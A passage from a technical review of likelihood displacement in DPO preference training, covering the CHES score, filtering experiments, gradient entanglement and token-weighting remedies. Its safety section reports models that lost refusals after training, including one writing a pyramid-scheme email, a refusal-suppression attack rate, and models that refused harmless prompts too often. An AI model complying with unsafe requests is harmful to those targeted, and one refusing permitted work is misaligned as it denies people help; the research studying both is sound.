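and its sign depends only on which response is longer. The pairs that Razin and colleagues print from the two ends of the ranking fit this. One of Llama-3-8B's ten highest-scoring pairs has a chosen response of 210 tokens and a rejected one of 425, which the approximation puts at about $+45{,}000c$. One of its ten lowest-scoring pairs is a crab bisque recipe of 508 tokens over a rejected response of 16 tokens, which consists of a title and a statement of confidence. That pair comes out at about $-250{,}000c$.

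Both responses in the high-scoring pair answer a word problem about the price of two birdhouses. The chosen response finds the correct price of \$32, while the rejected one mistakes the profit on a birdhouse for its cost. Most people would call this a useful training example, since only one answer is right. A pair can therefore score high even when one response is clearly better than the other.

Some of the length effect is probably real. DPO adds up log-probabilities over tokens, so a long rejected response has more terms pulling on the shared parameters than a short chosen one has to resist them. But a developer who discarded the highest-scoring pairs would mostly keep those in which the better answer is the longer one, and could end up training the model to be long-winded. To avoid this, Razin and colleagues defined a length-normalised score for filtering data:

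$$\overline{\text{CHES}} = \frac{\langle H^+, H^-\rangle}{n_+\,n_-} - \frac{\|H^+\|^2}{n_+^2}$$

This is the original formula with average embeddings in place of sums. Suppose the chosen response has two tokens, so its average is $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the rejected responses with sums $(4,2)$, $(1,3)$ and $(2,6)$ have two, two and four tokens. The responses with sums $(1,3)$ and $(2,6)$ both have the average $(0.5, 1.5)$ and score −1, so doubling the length no longer changes the score. The response with sum $(4,2)$ has the average $(2,1)$ and scores +1.

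### Testing the score on two datasets

Razin and colleagues tested the original score, without length normalisation, on two public datasets. They used 5,000 random pairs from UltraFeedback, in which a language model rated answers from various language models, and 9,691 human-judged pairs from AlpacaFarm. They removed pairs with an empty response or a prompt that was empty or very long.

For each model, the researchers ranked the pairs by CHES score and picked five subsets of 512 pairs: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset with DPO and measured how the average log-probability of the chosen responses in that subset changed. They did three runs per subset, each making one pass through the data in 16 training steps, with a batch size of 32 and $\beta = 0.1$.

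On UltraFeedback, subsets at higher score percentiles always had a worse change in their chosen responses' log-probability, in both models in the main comparison (Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B). Training on the highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely, as DPO is supposed to. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, with IPO instead of DPO, and with OLMo-1B. Multiplying the learning rate by five or halving it made little difference.

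A random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of putting five subsets in the right order, so the agreement across models and datasets is good evidence that the score measures something real. But this evidence comes from averages over 512 pairs, so a developer can't tell from it how reliable the score is for a single pair, or how much a high-scoring pair would matter in a dataset where most pairs score low.

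The bigger doubt is about length, because the highest-scoring subsets tend to contain short chosen responses and long rejected ones, and the lowest-scoring subsets the reverse. Length also affects the measured outcome, since a log-probability is a sum over tokens. If every token gains 0.01, a chosen response of 500 tokens gains 5 and one of 16 tokens gains only 0.16. Ranking the pairs by length alone, using $n_+(n_- - n_+)$, might therefore have predicted a good part of the result. Razin and colleagues did not compare CHES with such a ranking or repeat the percentile test with the length-normalised score. We therefore know that CHES works as a predictor on these datasets, but not how much of its success comes from the geometry.

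### Two measures that failed

They compared the score with two other measures of similarity. The first was edit distance, the number of tokens needed to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. Earlier researchers had suggested that a small edit distance causes displacement. The second was the inner product between the last hidden embeddings of the two responses, a natural choice because the last embedding depends on the whole text.

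Neither measure predicted displacement. In almost all the subsets selected with them, including those with the most similar responses, the chosen responses became more likely on average, and the few decreases were minor. This also suggests that a typical batch of UltraFeedback pairs causes little displacement in such a short run, and that displacement comes mainly from pairs near the top of the CHES ranking.

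The theorem partly explains both failures. Edit distance counts tokens that match, but responses can also interfere through tokens that don't, as in the middle row of the coefficient table. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this isn't something I'll assist with" share few words, but a model may represent them similarly. The last hidden embedding comes after the end of the response, so it isn't among the embeddings in the formula. The inner product of two such embeddings also leaves out how strongly the chosen response supports itself, which the $\|H^+\|^2$ term in CHES measures.

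Datasets in which the two responses differ by only a few tokens do show displacement, and Razin and colleagues accept those results. But they reject edit distance as a general ranking for ordinary datasets.

### Why a score for a hidden embedding works at all

The score's success is slightly surprising, because in the derivation one position can affect another only through the unembeddings. In a real transformer, all positions also share the layers that compute the embeddings, and a training step that makes the rejected response less likely changes those layers too.

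The score may predict displacement for a broader reason than the one in the theorem. If two positions produce nearly the same hidden embedding, the earlier layers probably processed them in similar ways, and a change to those layers would affect both. The percentile experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it involved training whole models and measuring only the outcome.

The score also describes the model as it was before training, and sixteen small steps are only a weak test of how long it stays accurate. A developer who trains for thousands of steps might need to recompute the scores during training.

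### Less displacement, but not better answers

Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES score would improve a model's answers to ordinary prompts. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using Llama-3-8B and the full UltraFeedback dataset of about 60,000 pairs. They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for such judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

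| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO after CHES filtering, 90% of pairs kept | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO after CHES filtering, 50% of pairs kept | 6.16% | 11.93% |

Filtering made the answers worse, and the stricter filter did more harm. Computing the scores for the filter took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, while training on the whole dataset took about 40.

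The standard error for plain DPO was about 1.3 percentage points, so the loss from removing a tenth of the pairs could be chance. The loss from removing half is harder to explain that way, but Pang and colleagues did not train on a random half of the data for comparison, so the model may have done worse only because it saw fewer examples. They took the plain DPO model from another group's public release and trained on the filtered data themselves, so differences in training settings could account for part of the gap. They also don't specify whether they normalised the scores for length, and without normalisation the filter would have favoured pairs with long chosen responses. They were also proposing a rival method, which performed much better.

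Even so, the result is what one would expect if displacement on ordinary prompts is mostly benign. Preventing harmless displacement brings little benefit, and the filter removes training pairs to do it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general objection that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information about which answer is better. The birdhouse pair is a good example. Pang and colleagues did not measure the chosen responses' log-probabilities in this comparison, so their result doesn't contradict the percentile experiment. The score may predict displacement correctly but still be a poor way to choose which pairs to keep.

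Pang and colleagues also used a separate text-embedding model to compare the distance between the two responses in each UltraFeedback pair with the gap between their ratings. The correlation was negative, meaning that responses further apart tended to have closer ratings. They call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is responsible. CHES uses hidden embeddings instead, so the finding doesn't carry over directly, but it doesn't support the idea that similar responses are always close in quality.

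### Where the probability goes

A high CHES score also doesn't show whether displacement is benign or catastrophic. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how fast any third response $z$ gains or loses probability. As in the one-token case, one part depends on how well the unembedding of $z$'s first token aligns with the difference between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected responses' first tokens. The rest consists of inner products between the hidden embeddings of $z$ and those of the two responses, again with coefficients between −2 and 2.

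They could set the coefficients to one for the chosen response because most of them were positive. They found no such regularity for an arbitrary third response, so the formula can't be reduced to a simple score in that case. For most UltraFeedback prompts, it would also be hard to say which of the responses that gained probability were worse than the chosen one.

Answers to prompts that a model ought to refuse are much easier to check, because a judge can classify each one as a refusal or not. Razin and colleagues studied these prompts next, and used the length-normalised score to filter the training data.

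## Safety training that lowered refusal rates

Razin and colleagues trained two chat models on preference pairs meant only to make them refuse unsafe requests, and both models refused less often than before. The experiment is the clearest case of catastrophic displacement in full-length answers.

### Two models, 370 unsafe requests

The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues took its 450 basic prompts, dropped 15 that lacked human-labelled responses, and split the rest into about 370 for training and 65 for testing. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose developers had already trained them to refuse many such requests.

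Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, so the data was on-policy. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If there was one of each, the refusal became the chosen response. If both were the same type, a reward model called PairRM picked the better one. Razin and colleagues then trained each model on its own pairs with one pass of DPO, or about 12 steps.

| Model | Refused before DPO | Refused after DPO |
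|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops in refusal rate on the test prompts were similar. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that an early GPT-4 Turbo complied with 25% of its unsafe prompts and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with 67%. DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's compliance from about the GPT-4 Turbo level to about the Mistral level.

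One training prompt was a request for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused in both sampled responses before DPO. After DPO, it wrote the email, with a subject line about the secrets to healthy living.

### How two refusals can lead to compliance

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. In those pairs, the label records only which refusal PairRM scored higher, so it carries no information about whether to refuse. Picking the chosen response at random gave similar results.

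Gemma-2B-IT's two responses to a request for help infiltrating a government agency show what DPO does with such a pair. The chosen one begins "I cannot provide a detailed outline" and the rejected one "I cannot provide guidance". Write $s$ for the shared opening "I cannot provide", and $u^+$ and $u^-$ for what follows it. The margin is then

$$\big[\log \pi(s\mid x) + \log \pi(u^+\mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log \pi(s\mid x) + \log \pi(u^-\mid x,s)\big]$$

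and the two $\log \pi(s\mid x)$ terms cancel. Nothing in the loss for this pair rewards the model for keeping "I cannot provide" likely, although those are the words that commit it to refusing. Their probability can still change, because the training steps that separate the two endings alter parameters that the opening also depends on.

The two refusals are much alike after the opening, so the model probably represents them similarly, which makes displacement likely. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 59.2 in Gemma-2B-IT and by 48.1 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Much of that probability went to compliance, the main alternative to refusal. Razin and colleagues compare this to the model that learned to prefer "No" over "Never" and started to answer "Yes".

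Razin and colleagues trained the models separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. In both cases, the chosen responses became less likely and refusal rates dropped. The comparison fits the pairs of refusals but not the pairs of non-refusals, where the chosen response answers the unsafe request. If its probability had gone to responses of the opposite kind, the models should have refused more. Perhaps it went to other ways of complying, or perhaps the training damaged the models' earlier safety training more generally. Other researchers had already found that SFT on harmless-looking data can weaken refusals. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened.

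Pairs of two refusals also become more common as a model gets safer. If a model refuses 99% of the time, at least 98% of its pairs are two refusals. A developer who repeats this procedure, drawing new pairs from the improved model each time, would therefore have less and less useful data to train on.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to prevent the drop:

- They added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the model for making the chosen response more likely.
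- They replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each made up of a refusal and a non-refusal that people had labelled. A diverse set of other models had written these responses.
- They kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, meaning those whose two responses the model represents least alike.

The middle columns show the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability.

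| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

The filter worked better than the SFT term, even though Razin and colleagues had tuned that term's strength to maximize the refusal rate on the training prompts. The results with IPO were similar.

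In the last row, after filtering, the chosen responses still lost much of their probability, yet the model refused more often. In Gemma-2B-IT, the loss was about three quarters as large as with all the pairs. Most of this displacement was presumably benign, with probability moving from one refusal to another. A developer who tracked only the chosen responses' log-probability would therefore have rejected filtering, even though it worked better than the SFT term.

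The filter may not need the CHES score. Pairs of the same type (two refusals or two non-refusals) tended to score high and mixed pairs tended to score low, so the filter mostly had the same effect as simply keeping the mixed pairs. There can't have been many of these, because a model's refusal rate equals the share of pairs with two refusals plus half the share of mixed pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a refusal rate of 74.4%, and more than 70% of its pairs had two refusals, so at most about 9% were mixed, or some 33 pairs. (This is approximate, because the models wrote the training responses at a slightly higher sampling temperature than the test responses.) Razin and colleagues did not try the simpler rule. They found that keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more made refusal rates drop again. By the estimate above, 15% must include some pairs of the same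 type, so a few of them seem to be tolerable.

The experiment also didn't include a comparison with a random 5% of the pairs. The filtered dataset has fewer than 20 pairs, which fit into a single training step. Some of the harm may therefore have disappeared because the model trained less, but that can't explain why refusals rose.

*Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, argues that displacement comes from the loss rather than the data, as a structural artefact of how DPO and related methods compute gradients. The SORRY-Bench results are compatible with both explanations, since Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals either by changing the loss or by changing the preference pairs.

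### How far the result carries

Both models are small and date from 2024, and 370 prompts are very few by the standards of real safety training. The learning rate was also high. Razin and colleagues tried five values and chose the largest that still lowered the loss by the end of training. For the original pairs, this was 50 times the rate in their main test of the CHES score on UltraFeedback. A lower rate might have done less damage. The same procedure also gave the gold pairs an advantage, because their learning rate was one-fifth of the rate for the original pairs.

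The drop is more striking because the training aimed only at refusal, so the models weren't trading safety for helpfulness. But that single aim also makes the remedies harder to judge, since a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would get a perfect score. Razin and colleagues reported no test for this, while *DOG-DPO* (2026), which also uses geometry to select safety pairs, tested its models on 250 safe prompts and a benchmark of general knowledge.

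The filter discards at least 85% of the data, but Chen and colleagues' concern about losing useful pairs is weaker when both responses refuse the same unsafe request, because they differ mostly in wording. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also found that less data can be enough. On Llama-3.1-8B, DPO on 5,406 filtered safety pairs worked better than DPO on the larger set they came from. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, an attack that tries to suppress refusals succeeded 24.0% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality pairs and 26.3% after training on 2,000 unfiltered ones. These two success rates come from single runs, so they show at most that halving the data did no obvious harm.

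DPO on ordinary data can also reduce refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points across three benchmarks in the model that saw no safety data in the last stretch of pretraining, and by 6.8 points in the model that did. For the first model, the drop ranged from 1.6 points on the easiest benchmark to 15.5 on the hardest, so a developer who tested only on the easiest could have missed most of the loss. Displacement may not be the cause, because users may have voted for answers that complied.

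### Whose responses to pair

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that safety training worked less well when the chosen responses came from a much stronger model, even though this is an obvious way to avoid similar pairs. After giving six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters SFT on general and safety data, they ran DPO on pairs built in different ways from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. GPT-4o then rated each model's answers to 100 harmful requests from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of answers that got a 5.

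| Model | Both from the model itself | Original human-labelled pairs | Best and worst from 11 models | GPT-4o chosen, own rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 22 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 27 | 30 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 25 | 5 | 52 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27 | 35 | 30 | 66 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29 | 41 | 39 | 66 |

With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the results in the last column are far worse than the others for every model. The data source made little difference to scores on general tests such as MMLU.

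Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the model learning shortcuts. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model wrote every rejected one, the training loss dropped to almost zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell the two sets apart nearly perfectly. The model could lower the loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning anything about safety. To find out which feature distinguished the sources, Wang and colleagues used pairs with a chosen response from the original dataset and a rejected one from the model. Training on these pairs gave a harmful-answer rate of 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths, 60% when they removed formatting artefacts, and 53% when they matched the responses' relevance. None of these features was the main cause, so the shortcut explanation remains plausible but unproven.

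Across all the models and datasets, safety was best when the classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses moderately well. It was worse both when the two were almost indistinguishable, which agrees with Razin and colleagues, and when they were trivially easy to tell apart. The second result complicates the advice to make pairs as distinct as possible. The gold pairs in the SORRY-Bench experiment were very distinct and did no harm, but other models had written both the chosen and rejected responses, so authorship was a poor clue to which was chosen. It seems to help if the two responses differ in whether they are safe and in as little else as possible.

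Wang and colleagues got their best results by training models on their own responses, but when Razin and colleagues did the same, refusal rates fell sharply. Differences in how the pairs were built may explain this. Wang and colleagues sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. Their models had just come out of SFT and may have varied more in whether they refused. Razin and colleagues had only two responses per prompt, from models that usually refused.

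The test compares data sources with each other, not with the models before DPO, so the high rates may mean that DPO failed to make the models safer rather than that it made them more dangerous. The test also counts only the most harmful answers, not all failures to refuse. By a cruder measure that looks for stock refusal phrases, Llama-2-7B failed to refuse 66% of the time when trained on its own responses and 64% of the time when trained on GPT-4o's.

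Training on refusals from an outside source can also make a model refuse too much. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training for a small language model. Its developers first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses and their SFT model's answers as the rejected ones. The SFT model assigned the human wording a very low probability, and training towards it raised the refusal rate too far and made the model lose other abilities. The developers then used a system prompt to have the SFT model write the refusals itself, which taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects.

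### Rules that developers now use

Several recent recipes would have excluded most of the pairs that lowered refusal rates on SORRY-Bench. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) scores every response for risk, then removes pairs whose scores are too close, which would exclude two similar refusals, and pairs whose chosen response isn't safe enough, which would exclude two non-refusals. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) has similar safety rules. The chosen response must score above 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. Neither response may be more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model can't learn to prefer a certain length instead of safety.

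*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) also addresses the opposite mistake, refusing harmless prompts. It pairs a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one for harmful prompts, and a helpful chosen response with a needless refusal for harmless prompts. Both chosen and rejected responses come from the same five open models, so no single model's style identifies the chosen response. However, the pairs were used to train reward models, so they don't show what effect DPO would have on the same data.

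Training on pairs that clearly contrast refusing with complying can still make a model write worse. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used such pairs to train a model in Hausa, a West African language. After DPO, the model still refused every harmful prompt and wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, but the Hausa in its refusals got worse. After SFT alone, 32% to 45% of its refusals had been of medium or high quality, depending on the training data, while after DPO 94% to 95% were of low quality. The loss rewarded the model for preferring refusal to compliance, but not for writing its refusals well.

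## Pairs that share most of their words

Two refusals often begin with the same words and differ only later. Yuan and colleagues studied even more similar pairs, in which the responses differ by a single word. They found that DPO can make the chosen response less likely because of the words it shares with the rejected one. They explain this by comparing the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities.

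### What one training step does to both responses

The gradient of a response's log-probability lists how fast that log-probability rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Let $g_c$ be this gradient for the chosen response and $g_r$ the one for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters by $C(g_c - g_r)$, where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the current margin. If the step is small, each log-probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

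$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-\mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement, because the change in each response's probability depends on the gradient of the other. If the inner product $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ were zero, the chosen response would always become more likely and the rejected one less likely. A large positive inner product means that the two log-probabilities depend on the parameters in much the same way, so lowering the probability of one response also lowers that of the other.

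Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, $C\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. A small step therefore can't lower the probability of the chosen response while raising that of the rejected one, but three other outcomes are possible. The table leaves out the factor $C$.

| Outcome | $\|g_c\|^2$ | $\|g_r\|^2$ | $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
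|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| Both fall | 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Both rise | 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

Suppose the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities have squared lengths of 4 and 9, and their inner product is 5. The chosen response's log-probability then changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one's by 5 − 9 = −4. The margin still grows by 3, so the loss falls even though both responses become less likely. DPO raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's only if the inner product is smaller than both squared lengths.

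Both responses can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient, and Yuan and colleagues often found this in practice.

### Responses that differ in one token

Suppose the chosen response is "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected one is "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". To work out what happens to each token, Yuan and colleagues replaced the network with a table of scores, one for every vocabulary token at every position. Training adjusts these scores directly.

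Tokens before the differing one contribute nothing to the update. In both responses, the model predicts the same token from the same preceding text, so the upward and downward pushes on that token's probability cancel exactly.

At the differing token, the chosen log-probability rises in proportion to $1 - p_+ + p_-$, as in the one-token theorem with a frozen hidden embedding.

After the differing token, both responses continue with the same words, but the model has read different text and gives those words different probabilities. Let $z$ be the next shared token, $q^+$ the model's probabilities after the chosen text and $q^-$ those after the rejected text. The log-probability of $z$ in the chosen response changes in proportion to

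$$-(1 - q^+_z)(q^+_z - q^-_z) \;-\; \sum_{v \neq z} q^+_v\,(q^-_v - q^+_v)$$

To show that this is never positive, Yuan and colleagues need an assumption from Pal and colleagues' earlier work on near-identical pairs. They assume that the model assigns the shared token at least as high a probability after the chosen text as after the rejected text, and assigns every other token a probability that is no higher after the chosen text than after the rejected text. Both terms then lower the probability of the chosen response, and each further shared token can lower it more.

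For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens at each shared position, and the correct one has a probability of 0.8 after the chosen text and 0.6 after the rejected text. The formula gives −0.04 − 0.04 = −0.08 for each shared token. If the differing tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the chosen one gains 0.8. Ten shared tokens cancel that gain, and with more than ten the whole chosen response becomes less likely.

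The result depends heavily on this assumption. If the probabilities 0.8 and 0.6 were swapped, each shared token would gain 0.16 instead of losing 0.08. The assumption is plausible when the differing word is an error that makes the rest of the sentence surprising. But there is no obvious reason why "sentiment based on my judgement" should follow "Positive" more naturally than "Negative", and in a real vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, the condition will hardly ever hold for every token.

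The table of scores is also an unusual model because it applies the same update to a position in both responses, even though the scores there differ, and doesn't let one position affect another. In a real network, all positions share parameters, so the probabilities of the words before the differing token can change too. Yuan and colleagues examined this for pairs that differ only in their last token, with the hidden embeddings frozen. The last token of the chosen response still becomes more likely, but the same training step also changes the probabilities of the shared words before it. If the drop in those probabilities outweighs the last token's gain, the whole response becomes less likely. This happens more easily when the shared opening is long.

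### Sentiment labels in four formats

Yuan and colleagues also tested answers longer than a single word in their sentiment experiment with GPT-2 small. They ran SFT and then DPO, with the label written in four ways. The rejected response was always the chosen one with the wrong label.

| Format | Chosen response for a positive message | Chosen log-probability under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | Rose |
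| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | Fell |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | Did not rise |

Yuan and colleagues found the same order in the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the single-token format, the similarity soon dropped below zero and stayed there. With a suffix it was positive, and higher for the long suffix than for the short one.

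They also compared the gradients token by token in the format with a prefix and a suffix. The gradients of "positive" and "negative" had a negative similarity, while those of identical words in the two responses were much more similar, with some similarities close to 1. So the shared words make the gradients of the two responses more similar even though they carry none of the preference, and only the word that does carry it makes them less similar.

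The experiment supports the trend more than it supports the exact condition. In the two suffix formats, Yuan and colleagues measured an inner product that never grew large enough to meet the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, but the probability fell anyway. They suggest this happened because the small-step approximation is too loose. The formula also assumes training on a single pair. In this experiment, the other pairs in the dataset all had the same suffix, and some had the labels reversed, so they could have interfered.

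### Summaries that rise and fall together

Entanglement also appears in pairs that are not near-copies. Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one pass on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between two summaries of the same post. On held-out pairs, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries tended to rise and fall together from step to step, while the margin between them grew. Under plain DPO, both log-probabilities mostly ended lower than they started, and those of the rejected summaries fell further. Losses that directly reward the chosen response kept its log-probability rising.

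These runs show that the two log-probabilities are linked, but not that shared words cause the link. Two summaries of one post also have the same topic, style and approximate length, and any of these could make their gradients similar.

### Gradients and hidden embeddings

The gradient condition and the CHES score come from the same calculation. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the unembeddings is the token's prediction error multiplied by the hidden embedding. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore the term $b_{kl}\langle h^+_k, h^-_l\rangle$ in the formula that Razin and colleagues derived for longer responses. Their formula is $\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ when the model's only parameters are the unembeddings and the hidden embeddings. The rate of −2.3 for "No" in the three-word example is the same quantity.

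The CHES score simplifies this expression and reverses its sign. The gradient version covers every layer of the network and doesn't require guessing the coefficients, but it needs a backward pass for each response and has to compare vectors with billions of entries. CHES needs only a forward pass.

### When edit distance matters

The gradients also show why near-identical pairs are risky. Let $d = g_c - g_r$. In one step, the margin grows by $\|d\|^2$ and the chosen response's log-probability changes by $\langle g_c, d\rangle$, again leaving out $C$. If two long responses differ by one word, most of their gradients cancel, and $d$ can be much shorter than $g_c$. If $d$ has length 1 and $g_c$ has length 10, the margin grows by 1, while the chosen response's log-probability can change by anything from −10 to +10. Training may therefore change both responses' log-probabilities far more than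 it changes the margin between them.

Edit distance doesn't determine whether the chosen response becomes more or less likely. The responses differ by one word in all four sentiment formats, yet the chosen response became more likely in one format and less likely in others. Adjusting edit distance for length would rank the single-token, short-suffix and long-suffix formats correctly, but it still wouldn't show whether the differing word is at the start or the end of a response.

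Few pairs in ordinary datasets such as UltraFeedback are near-copies, so ranking them by edit distance presumably compares pairs that nearly all differ substantially in wording. That would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that edit distance did not predict displacement there, without contradicting the results for pairs that differ by one word.

### Training on the words that differ

If shared words cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to leave them out of the comparison. Token-level methods give each token a weight $w$ and replace the difference inside the DPO loss with

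$$\sum_t w^+_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t)} \;-\; \sum_t w^-_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t)}$$

where each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. For the sentiment pair, a weight of 1 on "Positive" and "Negative" and 0 on everything else would leave only the comparison between the labels. The model still reads the masked words, and their probabilities can still change because they share parameters with the labels.

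Yuan and colleagues proposed learning such a mask during training, with a penalty that keeps the number of selected tokens small. Later methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. *TD-DPO* (2026) distinguishes methods that weight all tokens from those that train on only a few.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) counted tokens in 4,000 training pairs and masked every type that made up more than 0.2% of the total. This covered about 50 types, such as "the", commas and line breaks. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, these types accounted for 36% to 41% of response tokens, depending on the tokenizer, and about half of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses. Masking them lowered the cosine similarity of the two gradients at every checkpoint measured.

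The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Masked token types | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 50.43% |
| 50 random types | 50.18% |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.15% |
| About 50 most frequent | 53.06% |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.70% |

The gain at 50 types is larger than the reported uncertainty of about 0.7 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by a similar amount. But masking 25 or 100 types made the model worse than plain DPO. A developer would have to find the right threshold for each dataset. Because masking helped only near one setting, the gain is also weak evidence that frequent words were the problem.

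A word's frequency also doesn't show whether both responses in a pair contain it. In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared each token with all the tokens in the other response and gave close matches less weight. They argue that when both responses contain the same word, training pushes the model to make it both more and less likely. On the Llama-3.1-8B base model, after SFT, their method raised the AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate from 22.45% with DPO to 28.36%, while random weights lowered it to 19.07%, so uneven weighting doesn't help by itself. However, the method also adds a term that rewards the chosen response's log-probability, so the weights may not account for all of the gain.

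Matching words without regard to context can protect a mistake from the penalty on rejected tokens. If a wrong answer contains a mistaken "2" and the right answer has a "2" elsewhere, the mistake counts as shared. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients instead. For each rejected token, it computes the inner product of the token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response, and with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two products sets the token's weight, and a higher value means a weaker penalty.

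They trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and general knowledge. The average score was 39.86 before preference training, 41.02 after plain DPO, 40.52 with Li and colleagues' method and 41.99 with the gradient-based weights. Compared with plain DPO, the gradient-based weights raised the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 45.45 to 49.81, but lowered it on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 33.26 to 29.76.

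The gap between plain and weighted DPO was much larger when Dutulescu and colleagues lowered $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.002$, plain DPO lost almost all its performance, while the weighted version reached its best average, 47.82. This fits the idea that penalising useful tokens does more damage the more training changes the model.

Some of that stability could come from a weaker penalty overall, because the formula keeps every rejected token's weight between about 0.27 and 0.73. In the earlier example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, halving the weight of the whole rejected response changes the chosen response by 4 − 2.5 = +1.5 instead of −1. But the rejected response also rises, by 5 − 4.5 = +0.5. Dutulescu and colleagues tested this explanation with random and uniform weights with the same average, and both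 did worse than the gradient-based weights. Computing the gradient-based weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, though later runs on the same data can reuse them.

Developers can also avoid shared suffixes when they build the pairs. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for pivotal tokens, single tokens that greatly change a model's chance of reaching the right answer. The search samples many continuations from different points in an answer and measures how often they succeed to find where the success rate changes sharply. The text up to that point becomes the prompt, a token that raises the success rate becomes the chosen response, and one that lowers it becomes the rejected response.

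| Training after SFT | GPQA | MATH | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
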